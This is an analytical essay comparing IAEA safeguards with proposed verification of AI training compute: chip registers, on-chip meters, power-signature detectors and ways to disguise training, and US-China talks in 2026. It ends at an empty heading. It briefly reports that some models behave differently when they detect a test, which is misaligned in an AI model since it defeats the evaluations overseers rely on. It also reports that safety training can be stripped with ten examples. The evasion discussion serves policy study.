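In her review of Coe and Vaynman's collusion article for Maddux and Macdonald, Roehrlich asks how it would explain earlier superpower cooperation, including the founding of the IAEA. She notes that the word "proliferation" appears only once in the hundreds of pages of records from the 1956 conference on the IAEA Statute, in a warning about too much paper. The idea may still have been present, since Bechhoefer and Stein suspected in 1957 that both superpowers wanted few nuclear states. But cooperation clearly began well before the date Coe and Vaynman give for collusion.

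*Nuclear Proliferation, Inspections, and Ambiguity* (2012) uses formal models to reach a conclusion similar to Roehrlich's. It compares a model in which a government keeps its rivals guessing about its weapons with one in which they can verify what it has. Rivals are willing to offer more for restraint they can verify, so they might reward a country for accepting inspection. Japan's first request fits this argument, since Japan accepted safeguards in 1959 to get uranium for a research reactor.

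Benefits explain Soviet policy less well. Moscow valued the agency's scientific and promotional work before and after June 1963, so this work cannot explain why the Soviet vote changed.

Other scholars emphasise American power. Bell et al. (2023) summarise research that credits the United States with coercing or persuading West Germany, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan to abandon nuclear weapons programmes, and with using its leverage over other countries' civil nuclear industries. The historian Francis Gavin, whose work Maddux and Macdonald also review, uses archival evidence to argue that the United States has tried since 1945 to stop the bomb spreading to both friends and enemies. Drawing on declassified papers and interviews, Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller show that even after the United States failed to stop Israel, South Africa and Pakistan from building nuclear weapons, it pressed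 them not to test or reveal them.

Nuti and Roehrlich both think this research makes American policy look too consistent. In the late 1950s the United States chose to share some control of nuclear weapons with its NATO allies, and it spread civil reactors around the world under Atoms for Peace. The argument from American power is still strong for the IAEA, since half of the agency's safeguards agreements in 1970 were transfers from the United States. But American pressure cannot explain why the Soviet Union voted for inspectors, because it did not depend on American reactors or fuel.

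### What the powers have to give up

For rival powers to have third parties inspected, each must stop offering favoured states a way around the rules and accept their resentment when it presses them to comply. Each must also believe that its rival is doing the same. The inspected states need a reason to comply, such as access to civil technology or confidence that their neighbours will not arm. Because these inspections don't expose the powers' own secrets, rivals can reach this kind of agreement even when they trust each other very little.

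When the powers inspect each other, each lets a rival learn about its own forces. Pressing other states harder does not reduce that risk, but inspection that reveals less does. In the invented example, if every ten percentage points of detection gave away information worth 2 instead of 4, the deal would hold at any detection level from 60 to 80 per cent.

Coe and Vaynman describe several ways to achieve this. Satellites made inspectors unnecessary for the SALT I agreement, which limited missile launchers. Talks on a similar freeze had failed in 1964. A neutral inspector, which Coe and Vaynman call a "third-party monitor" (not to be confused with inspection of third parties), could report only whether a state had complied, but both sides would have to trust that the other had not placed spies on its staff. For the missile treaty of 1987, American negotiators dropped their demand for inspections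 anywhere at any time and proposed a sensor at the exit of a missile plant that could show whether a missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The United States and the Soviet Union reached that agreement 24 years after both had voted to inspect other countries' large reactors.

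## What an AI compute monitor could check

An AI compute monitor would count advanced chips, the data centres that house them, and the operations (additions and multiplications) used in large training runs. A training run uses examples to adjust a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Researchers measure a run's size by its number of operations, which a monitor could estimate from how many chips were used, how fast they are and how long they ran, much as IAEA inspectors estimate a reactor's plutonium production from its heat output.

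In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) gives three reasons for controlling compute rather than data, algorithms or finished models. Large runs need buildings and a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. Governments can restrict sales of advanced chips. Computing operations can be counted, so a treaty can set a numerical limit on them.

### How many chips a large run needs

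Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that researchers often use as a unit, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed. In training, chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other, so assume that they achieve 40 per cent of full speed. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, one chip then performs

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ operations

A run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days therefore needs about 32,000 chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 MW, so this run would need a site of about 32 MW.

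| Operations in the run | H100s needed for 90 days | Electric power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 320 | 0.3 MW |
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 3 MW |
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 32 MW |
| 10²⁷ | 320,000 | 320 MW |

The table covers the range of current proposals. Koopmanschap and Barten compared draft agreements that would ban training runs above ceilings ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The European Union's AI Act already imposes extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

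The run would require fewer chips if they were newer. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which followed the H100, each perform roughly 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so about 13,000 of them could complete the run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. If each drew twice as much power as an H100, the site would need about 26 MW. A fixed limit on the number of chips would therefore allow more computing with every generation, which is one reason to count in "H100-equivalents", a measure of computing speed.

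Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 MW, mainly by their cooling equipment. They base this on one test, in which software that classifies satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. If 10 MW is the threshold, satellites would find a site built to perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, but not one built for 10²⁵.

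A longer run needs fewer chips. Over a full year, about 7,900 H100s drawing 8 MW could perform 10²⁶ operations. To find every site that could do this, a monitor would have to detect sites slightly smaller than those satellites reliably reveal. Koopmanschap and Barten also cannot rule out that a determined state could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, a range that includes the 32,000 in the example.

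Lower limits also mean more data centres to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. By comparison, the IAEA had 78 reactors to inspect in 1970.

### Chips compared with nuclear material

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several propose controls on chips like those on fissile material, because both are scarce physical inputs to a dangerous product.

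In some ways, though, a chip is more like a reactor than like plutonium, because it makes a product without being used up. An inspector can measure the plutonium a reactor has made, but a chip normally keeps no record of the models it has trained. A complete inventory of chips would show where they were, but not whether they had been used to answer customers' questions or to train a new model. A monitor would need separate evidence of how their owners used them.

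Chips also leave weaker physical traces. Nuclear material is radioactive, and inspectors can detect minute amounts of it in samples from a building. Chips give off only heat. A site with 10,000 H100s needs cooling towers or large water-cooled equipment, which are unusual on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

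The supply of chips is much easier to watch than the supply of uranium. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Several countries sold uranium, and buyers with their own deposits could mine them. A country without access to TSMC or ASML has no comparable alternative for now. Ansari warns that this concentration may not last.

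The biggest disadvantage of monitoring chips rather than nuclear material is that what chips produce is easy to copy. Anyone who wants a second kilogram of plutonium has to make it, but a trained model is a computer file, so a thief can leave the original in place and make any number of copies. Running one copy also takes far fewer chips than training the model did. Counting chips is therefore most useful before a model is finished.

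Thresholds for AI also go out of date much faster. The IAEA has used 8 kg of plutonium as its significant quantity since the 1970s, but Ansari reports that the compute for leading training runs has doubled about every six months. At that rate it grows tenfold in 20 months, so a limit that covers only the largest runs today would soon cover many ordinary ones. For this reason, some researchers already want to raise the European threshold to 10²⁶.

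Better training methods have the opposite effect, because they let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given ability halves every year. A model that took 10²⁶ operations to train would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ three years later. A site with 4,000 H100s, drawing about 4 MW, could perform that many in 90 days. The limit would have to fall to keep covering the same ability, and satellite images would no longer reliably reveal sites this small.

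### Registers and inspections

A register would record the owner and location of every advanced chip from the factory onwards, and inspectors would visit data centres to check the register against the machines there. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide register combined with identity checks on buyers.

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research organisation Epoch AI used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but it identified the data centres for only 15 per cent of the total. They think researchers could trace many of the rest, which would leave around a million chips with unknown owners. If those chips were as fast as H100s, they could perform about 30 runs of 10²⁶ operations at once. A register started now would therefore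 have a large gap in its opening stock.

Cloud companies, which rent out chips, already keep records of how many each customer uses and for how long. Ansari rates these records as usable now, but they don't cover chips that a company or government runs for itself. A full register would also show other countries where a state keeps its computing capacity and how much it has, which matters if its armed forces use the same data centres.

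### Meters inside the chips

A chip could record its own work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that security features built into chips could give inspectors the fullest view of what the chips do. Some of these features are already common, such as a check that a chip starts only with approved software. The H100 also has counters that track its operations, but its makers designed them to find faults, and Ansari considers them weak protection against an operator who wants to mislead inspectors.

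A stronger design would spread thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each of which allows only a licensed amount of calculation. Ten thousand circuits of at most 40,000 transistors each would take up only about 0.5 per cent of an H100's 80 billion transistors, but nobody has built a working prototype.

On-chip meters are one of several methods that Ansari considers most necessary for a treaty and least ready. He cites an estimate that chips with these meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work began at the end of 2026, they would become widespread between about 2032 and 2034. Ansari argues that the meters would not have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering left evidence, which is also how the IAEA uses seals.

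Records of a chip's activity could expose a company's models, data and code unless inspectors analysed the records in a protected form. A government that bought chips from a company in a rival country might also fear that they contained a hidden way to spy on its work or shut the chips down.

### Devices on the network

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) cites research that found no single technique sufficient to assure two suspicious parties that a capable state has not tampered with a chip. To avoid this problem, the paper proposes a device that would sit on the cables between a data centre and the outside world.

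The device would compute hashes of all the data that passed. A hash is a short code that changes if the data changes but does not reveal the data. The inspectors would receive only the hashes, while the operator would keep the data and could monitor the inspectors' cable to check that it carried nothing else. Later, the inspectors could choose some hashes at random and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility, which would check the data without showing it to them.

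A monitor could check a random sample of records instead of all of them. If a share *p* of the records is false, the probability that *k* random checks find at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks would find at least one false record about 96 per cent of the time, however much data the site handled.

So far this is only a design. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The device would establish what entered and left a data centre. An operator could still train a model inside, but the device is meant to stop them from secretly sending the results out over the cables.

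### Power measurements

Researchers have tested power measurement more thoroughly, because it needs no changes to the chips. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, a chip similar to the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of computing. Their software distinguished training from inference (the use of a finished model) and from other work with 97 per cent accuracy, even when the models were new to it. The clearest sign was the adjustment of the model's weights, which happens only in training.

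They then tried four ways of disguising training. An improved detector caught at least 99 per cent of the recordings for three of them. For the fourth it caught 48 to 88 per cent, depending on the model, and at least 98 per cent after they added another rule.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a method that uses only recordings of permitted work and treats anything different as suspicious. On one H200, the method flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the recorded intervals of prohibited training. It depends on an honest initial recording of permitted work, and Kimpson found that it can fail without warning if that recording is corrupt.

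The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if probes on 32,000 chips each gave false alarms that often, inspectors would receive about 3,600 an hour. They would need a way to combine the signals before using the method on a whole site.

A single meter for the whole data centre would be simpler. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated one in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* and detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The most effective disguise they tried hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the meter detected at least 87 per cent of runs disguised this way.

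In small training experiments, that disguise also increased the compute needed by 93 to 267 per cent. If the same held for a run of 10²⁶ operations, the operator would need about 62,000 to 118,000 H100s instead of 32,000, which would make the site easier to find. However, the power data came from a model, not a real data centre, and other equipment with a similar rhythm could also trigger the alarm.

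Very detailed power measurements can reveal secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which physical signals of this kind exposed a model's design and weights, and even users' text. But their own detector worked almost as well when they kept only one measurement in 256, and the simulated facility meter needs only two readings a second. Slower meters should reveal less, so inspectors might be able to detect training almost as well while protecting an operator's secrets. Coe and Vaynman's model favours this kind of inspection between rivals.

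### Repeating declared work

Inspectors could also choose a piece of work that an operator had declared, rerun it on other machines and compare the results. A match would show that the declaration was accurate, but not that the operator had declared everything. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest comparing the compute used in all declared work with the total estimated from the power meters. Undeclared work would appear as a gap between the two, as missing material does in a nuclear material balance.

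Different chips can get slightly different answers to the same calculation because they round numbers and add them in different orders. An operator could therefore blame rounding for a mismatch that had another cause. For example, a calculator that rounds each result to three digits gets 100 if it starts with 100 and adds 0.4 twice, but 101 if it adds the two 0.4s together first.

In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found that these differences are predictable for inference. Results matched exactly when the type of chip, the software and a few other conditions were the same, except with some routines that add numbers in an unpredictable order. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduced calculations from several types of Nvidia chip on an ordinary processor, so inspectors would not need the same chips. Besides its hardware and software settings,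 the operator would mainly have to record how many requests the chip was handling together at each step.

Training is harder to repeat. *Hawkeye* (2026) warns that small discrepancies can build up over a repeated run and produce a model with different weights. Repeating an entire run of 10²⁶ operations would also occupy another 32,000 H100s for 90 days, so inspectors could realistically repeat only parts of it. Cankaya's results are encouraging for checks on how operators use finished models, but they do not show that inspectors could verify a large training run.

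Repeating the work requires the model's weights, code and data, which are more sensitive than anything the other methods need. Baker and colleagues propose keeping this material in small computing facilities that both sides could guard. None has yet been built for this purpose, and rivals would have to agree on where to put them and who could enter.

### Staff and intelligence services

Meters, network devices and repeated calculations work only at sites that inspectors know about. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) accepts that checks on declared chips cannot prevent work in small secret data centres. It argues that the checks would still be worthwhile because they could stop operators from using secretly developed methods on monitored chips, including those in the largest data centres.

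Finding the secret sites would depend more on people and intelligence services. Baker and colleagues suggest protecting whistleblowers, interviewing staff and using national intelligence. These methods need little new technology and have precedents in other fields, but their effectiveness against a secret AI project is uncertain and would depend on how many people knew about the project, how loyal they were and how well they could lie. The absence of whistleblowers would be only weak evidence of compliance.

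The IAEA has also relied on other governments to find secret plants. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, notes that states gave the agency satellite images and documents about Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment. Under the draft, the United States and China would each verify compliance independently, alongside an international body, and would promise not to interfere with each other's satellites and other remote sensing.

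Interviews could reveal commercial or military secrets unrelated to the treaty. A government that offers intelligence as evidence may refuse to explain how it obtained it, and other states then cannot check it. Close ties between inspectors and spies can also make states less willing to admit inspectors, as happened in Iraq in the 1990s.

### What a count of chips leaves out

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, objects that the comparison with the IAEA fails on the most important point, because inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, but no physical measurement shows what an AI model can do. Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it lacks one, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. An inspector could therefore know exactly how many operations a training run used without knowing whether the resulting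 model was dangerous.

Al Ramiah and colleagues agree that compute is only an indirect measure of risk, but they prefer it as a trigger because a compute limit can stop a training run before there is a dangerous model to test. They would use tests of general ability to adjust the limit. If a new model matched an older one's score with less compute, experts would lower the limit, leaving a margin because the tests are imprecise. This is easier than proving that a model is harmless, but it still depends on tests that accurately measure what models can do.

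Baker and colleagues distinguish two questions: whether a state obeys a rule, and whether the rule reduces the danger. A monitor could check only whether the state obeys the rule. It could still help answer the second question by confirming that the model a company tested was the one it later used, which would at least make the test results harder to fake.

The objection is a much stronger argument against a fixed limit than against counting. IAEA inspectors also relied on an indirect measure of a state's ability to build a bomb. They counted plutonium, and their counts were informative because the amount needed for a weapon hardly changed. But if leading training runs kept doubling in size every six months, they would be about 2,000 times larger by the time chips with built-in meters became widespread, even on the fastest schedule that Ansari cites. A treaty would need a way to change its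 limits several times before then.

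## What the United States and China would have to agree

Registers, meters and inspections could show how much computing a data centre has done. Before anyone could use them, the United States and China would have to agree whose data centres to check, which ones to exempt and what to do about a violation. The United States and the Soviet Union answered the nuclear versions of these questions between 1963 and 1968, mostly by agreeing to inspect other countries. If the United States and China did the same for AI, inspections would leave out most of the world's computing capacity.

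### Where the leading developers are

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites Epoch AI data showing that the United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's performance in AI clusters (large groups of AI chips wired together) and China has about 15 per cent, which leaves about 10 per cent for everyone else. If the world's roughly 20 million leading AI chips follow the same pattern, about 2 million are outside the two powers. At the speed of an H100, these could perform about 60 training runs of 10²⁶ operations at once. Inspectors working only in other countries would therefore have many chips to monitor, but they would miss about nine-tenths of the world's total.

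The United States and the Soviet Union also exempted themselves from safeguards in the 1960s, but this did not defeat the purpose, because both already had the bomb and wanted to stop other states from getting it.

The same reasoning fails for AI. The models people fear most do not exist yet, and American or Chinese companies will probably build them first, in the civil data centres that a treaty following the 1963 pattern would exempt.

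### Critics of the nuclear comparison

Hatz's review collects several other objections from critics. Nuclear weapons are a narrow kind of military technology, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, private companies do much of its development, people disagree about its dangers, and it changes fast and unpredictably.

Some of these points are stronger objections to comparing AI with bombs than to comparing AI monitoring with nuclear safeguards. IAEA inspectors worked in power stations and laboratories, which had civil uses too, and companies ran some of those plants. Large training runs are also fairly easy to detect. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, adds that the supply chain for AI chips is more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each item on the nuclear exporters' control list for goods with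 both civil and military uses has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies.

The disagreement about dangers is a more serious problem. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues think the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. They doubt that the major powers will reach a similar agreement on AI until those powers agree on what a stable balance would look like.

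A treaty that counts compute would also miss small changes to existing models, whatever limit it set on the size of training runs. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers weakened a commercial model's safety training with as few as ten training examples, for less than $0.20. Such a treaty could delay more capable models, but it could do little about the misuse of models that people already have.

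Hatz replies that the comparison is useful even where the two technologies differ, because researchers can take concepts for describing rivalry from nuclear history, learn from arrangements that failed, and discuss ambitious proposals more easily. This is a good reason to study the history, but it is weak support for any particular plan. Someone who proposes an AI agency still has to explain why two rivals would let it inspect them. They can't draw that explanation from the IAEA's history, because the Soviet Union admitted no inspectors until 1985.

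### Proposals for an international agency

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would rest on national rules. Companies would notify their government before a training run above about 10²⁶ operations. Later, they might also have to submit a risk assessment and wait for approval, and the largest data centres might have to send usage reports to auditors. The agency would align these national systems, monitor whether states followed its safeguards, and eventually pilot data-centre inspections. Like the IAEA, it would also promote research and share the technology's benefits.

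A second treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would give states a reason to join. States could import advanced chips only if the agency had certified their national rules. Each chip would have an identity number and an entry in a register. Later steps would add random audits of who held the chips, and then security features inside them.

This design would work best on countries that depend on American and allied suppliers, and less well on China. Belfield expects the agency to grow out of a network of government AI safety institutes founded by the United States, its allies and partners. He also explores a joint training project led by the United States, in which agreements with adversaries come last. China would be joining a system designed by its rival, mainly in return for chips that its rival controlled. Boudreaux and colleagues warn, based on the Baruch Plan, that a proposal that locks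 in one nation's lead will not look fair to the others.

Al Ramiah and colleagues want to be able to stop large training runs altogether. They would combine quotas on chip production with export controls, licences and limits built into the hardware, but they say they do not assume the political will exists.

The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would have the United States and China lead a coalition from the start. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and some kinds of AI research. Owners would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into a monitored facility. At 40 per cent of full speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a single group of chips below the limit would be of little use to someone trying to cheat.

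The ceiling is very low, however. Belfield puts the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twenty times as many as the draft would allow. Both governments would have to give up the race to build better models, and American officials say the United States must stay ahead in that race.

Gomes also wants a body with some of the IAEA's functions, but he starts from the needs of developing countries. Only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those offer the chips AI needs. He argues that if the leading states restrict access without offering a supervised alternative, users will turn to smuggled chips and unmonitored providers. India made a similar argument about uranium in 1960.

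### What Washington and Beijing have said

During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a formal dialogue on AI. Both governments worry about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported that the talks would be their first on AI under the Trump administration. Officials held them in September alongside trade negotiations, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive.

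Xi Jinping then visited Washington, and on 25 September the White House published its account of the results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The passage on AI, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits. The administration had adopted "super intelligence" as its name for AI. The two countries would hold the next exchange by November and set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other.

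The Chinese text is consistent with all of these points. Xinhua's *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) calls the forum a "China-US AI dialogue" and gives November for the next round. Both governments have therefore publicly committed to talk and to set up a channel for warnings. Neither commitment limits anyone's computing or allows inspections.

Describing what Washington wanted from the dialogue, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also spoke of preventing misunderstandings and keeping human judgment in control of the technology.

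Whether the November exchange took place depends on what counts as an exchange. The Korea Times took the deadline to mean the leaders' next meeting. Trump and Xi discussed AI at that meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, so on this reading they met the deadline. Neither *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (The Straits Times) nor *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (VOA) mentions a separate session between officials or says that the incident channel had opened.

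The main news from the Shenzhen talks was Bessent's announcement afterwards that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Even a written version would cover how armed forces use AI, and would not require either side to reveal what it trains or where.

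Trump's statements on AI are mixed. He told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails" and that both wanted "moderate regulations", according to Frudd (2026), *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*. But VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", which would seem to rule out an international agency. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* describes him as repeatedly dismissing fears that AI could threaten humanity. In June, Bessent had named a Chinese lead as America's biggest risk in AI, according to the headline of Seth's *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (2026).

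Chinese statements sound more favourable to joint control but are no more specific about inspection. Xi told Trump in September that AI must stay under human control and that the two countries should jointly prevent its misuse, according to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. He also said they should learn from each other's strengths and not guard against each other. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Xi, in Shenzhen, called for joint work against AI's security risks.

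China also has a plan for a world body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which its premier, Li Qiang, proposed in July 2025 with Shanghai as the likely headquarters. Chinese officials presented it mainly as a way to coordinate rules and share AI with developing countries. A year later, China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly from the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). The emphasis resembles Emelyanov's in 1962, when he wanted the IAEA to offer medical centres and fellowships before it sent inspectors. Such an organisation could one day take on safeguards, as the IAEA did, but nothing in Xi's reported remarks to Trump suggests that Beijing wants it to.

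The Soviet case is a reason not to treat such statements as final. Emelyanov denounced safeguards nine months before his government voted for them. However, the IAEA already had inspectors, a rulebook and a draft extension, so Moscow could change its policy with a single vote. In 2026 the United States and China have no comparable draft, so a leader who changed his mind would first have to start a negotiation.

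### Chip export controls

American restrictions on chip sales complicate that negotiation. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. According to The Straits Times, the new measures also covered data centres in other countries where Chinese customers rent computing power. Bessent said the H200 remained the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy under licence.

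The two governments have mostly kept the dispute out of their wider bargaining. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* noted that the new trade board announced around the May summit would deal with "non-sensitive goods" and seemed to leave aside advanced chips, AI and export controls. Excluding these subjects makes it easier to agree on coal and tariffs, but an agreement on monitoring compute would have to cover chips.

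American export controls give Beijing a reason to suspect any inspector. A register of chips would show Washington where China keeps its computing capacity and which chips got there in violation of American law. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be about 5,300 chips, enough for a training run of more than 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. A Chinese company that declared such chips would be giving evidence against its suppliers. An accurate initial count would probably require an amnesty for past purchases, which American prosecutors would dislike.

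The controls also let Washington offer China better chips in return for inspection, much as it once offered reactors and uranium to countries that accepted safeguards. But Bessent said China was ordering few H200s because it was trying to build its own chip industry, which he thought was many years behind. Asia Times reports a Chinese consensus that more curbs would only speed up that effort. If the effort succeeds, the American offer will be worth less each year. India showed in the 1960s that a buyer can refuse a supplier's terms and build its own plants, and China has far more industry than India had then.

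Lifting the controls first would not work either, because Washington would give up its main inducement before any inspection had taken place. The two steps would have to happen at the same time. For instance, Washington could license a batch of chips for a named Chinese data centre that inspectors could visit.

### The terms one by one

| Term | Settlement of 1963–68 | Visible support by late November 2026 |
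|---|---|---|
| Shared danger | More nuclear states, and for Moscow West Germany above all | Some, on misuse by terrorists and criminals |
| Who is inspected | States without nuclear weapons | None |
| Exemptions | Military programmes, the nuclear powers and small quantities | None |
| Common rulebook | INFCIRC/66, drafted with Soviet support | Slight, in the plan to exchange testing methods |
| Control of supply | No nuclear exports to non-nuclear states without safeguards | None jointly; the United States acts alone |
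| Seats and votes | A Board on which no state had a veto | None |
| Inspectors' nationality | International staff, whom a state could refuse one by one | None |
| Response to violations | Report to the Board and the Security Council | Slight, in the incident channel |

The United States and China could support the same inspections without having identical fears. In the 1960s Moscow worried mostly about West Germany and Washington had wider aims, yet both could support the same inspections. But the two governments' concerns would have to require inspecting the same sites. A government that fears terrorists will want to monitor small users and finished models, many of them in other countries. One that fears losing control of a very capable model will want to monitor the largest data centres, which are in the United States and China. The two governments agree more clearly on the danger from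 terrorists, which gives them little reason to inspect each other.

Military exemptions would be harder to define than they were for plutonium. The superpowers made their weapons material in separate plants, so they could exempt those plants and still put civil power stations under safeguards. AI chips can do military work one day and civil work the next. If the United States and China each exempted 10,000 H100s for their armed forces, each country's exempt chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about nine and a half months, compared with 90 days for a civil site with 32,000 H100s. With even this modest exemption, a ban on runs of that size would only delay them.

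The United States and China would have to agree on what counts as a large run. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention two typical thresholds, 10²⁵ operations for a training run and 10²⁰ operations a second for a site, which is equivalent to 100,000 H100s. At 40 per cent of full speed, a site that size would perform 10²⁵ operations in about three days, and a site half as large would take about six. A rule that covered only the largest sites would therefore miss many large runs, and inspectors would also need records of how sites were used.

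Belfield notes that an American executive order and a draft Chinese AI law both used compute thresholds. The American order is no longer in force, so the two countries have less apparent common ground than before. The planned exchange of testing methods is the closest thing to a first step, though it may prove sensitive. Hatz cites research on past nuclear safety cooperation which found that sharing more complex safety technology required a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing secrets. Sharing a test for whether a model can help with cyberattacks could carry the same risk.

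Soviet support for safeguards mattered in 1963 because Moscow was a rival nuclear supplier. China is not yet a rival supplier of the most advanced chips, but it could become one if its industry catches up. In an equivalent agreement, both powers would promise to refuse advanced chips to any country that did not accept inspection. The best time for Washington to seek such a promise is before China has many customers, but China may prefer to wait until it has them.

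Voting would cause more trouble than it did at the IAEA. The Soviet Union regularly lost votes there and stayed a member, partly because no vote could send inspectors to the Soviet Union. Under mutual inspection, a majority could order inspectors into either power's data centres. A veto would prevent this but would also let a violator block the case against it. The treaty could instead set the number and timing of routine visits, leaving the board to vote only on budgets, rule changes and findings of a breach. The two powers would still have to agree on who else sat on the board. China's 28 partners give it a reason to want broad membership, while Trump's objection to "globalist" rules suggests he would resist it.

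The United States and China would also have to agree on who carries out the inspections. Each would suspect the other's inspectors of spying. Inspectors from neutral countries would be easier to accept, but most people who know how to run a large training cluster work for a few companies, nearly all of them in the United States or China. An inspection agency would have to train its own staff and limit how often a state could refuse them.

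Punishment is the weakest of the eight terms, as it was in the 1960s. Both powers can veto Security Council action against themselves. Washington could once stop a foreign reactor by withholding enriched uranium, but a data centre keeps running for years after its last delivery of chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose fines and the seizure of illegal chips, which would work against a company if its government cooperated, but not against the government itself. The proposed licensing circuits inside chips would restore leverage similar to that of withholding fuel, if engineers could make them work.

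Hatz also describes a proposal in which each power would deter the other from seeking dominance by threatening to attack its AI infrastructure. This would not need an agency, but a mistaken report of cheating could start a conflict. The incident channel might help the two governments clear up such a mistake, as well as complaints about a treaty if they ever had one.

### Inspecting other countries only

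An agreement to inspect only third countries would require the least of the United States and China. It would follow the 1963 pattern and could use the two powers' control over chips. Hatz describes one version, O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", in which participating states would regulate their own leading developers, share the benefits of AI widely and jointly withhold chips and other essentials from states that stayed out.

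If it worked, such an agreement could stop a third country from secretly training a very large model. It would do nothing about the nine-tenths of cluster performance in the United States and China. It would also do little to keep advanced AI from spreading, because developers in both countries publish the weights of some of their models, and a government prevented by inspections from training its own model could download one of these. The superpowers did not have this problem in 1963, because neither was giving nuclear weapons to other countries. To make third-country inspection worthwhile, Washington and Beijing would also have to agree on which models their own companies may release.

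Developing countries would object that the powers were protecting their lead, and many of them have no AI chips to inspect. American allies with large data centres would ask why they had to admit inspectors when American companies did not. China might object too. The November restrictions cover foreign data centres that rent capacity to Chinese companies, so China could suspect the inspectors of checking on those customers for Washington.

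### Inspecting each other

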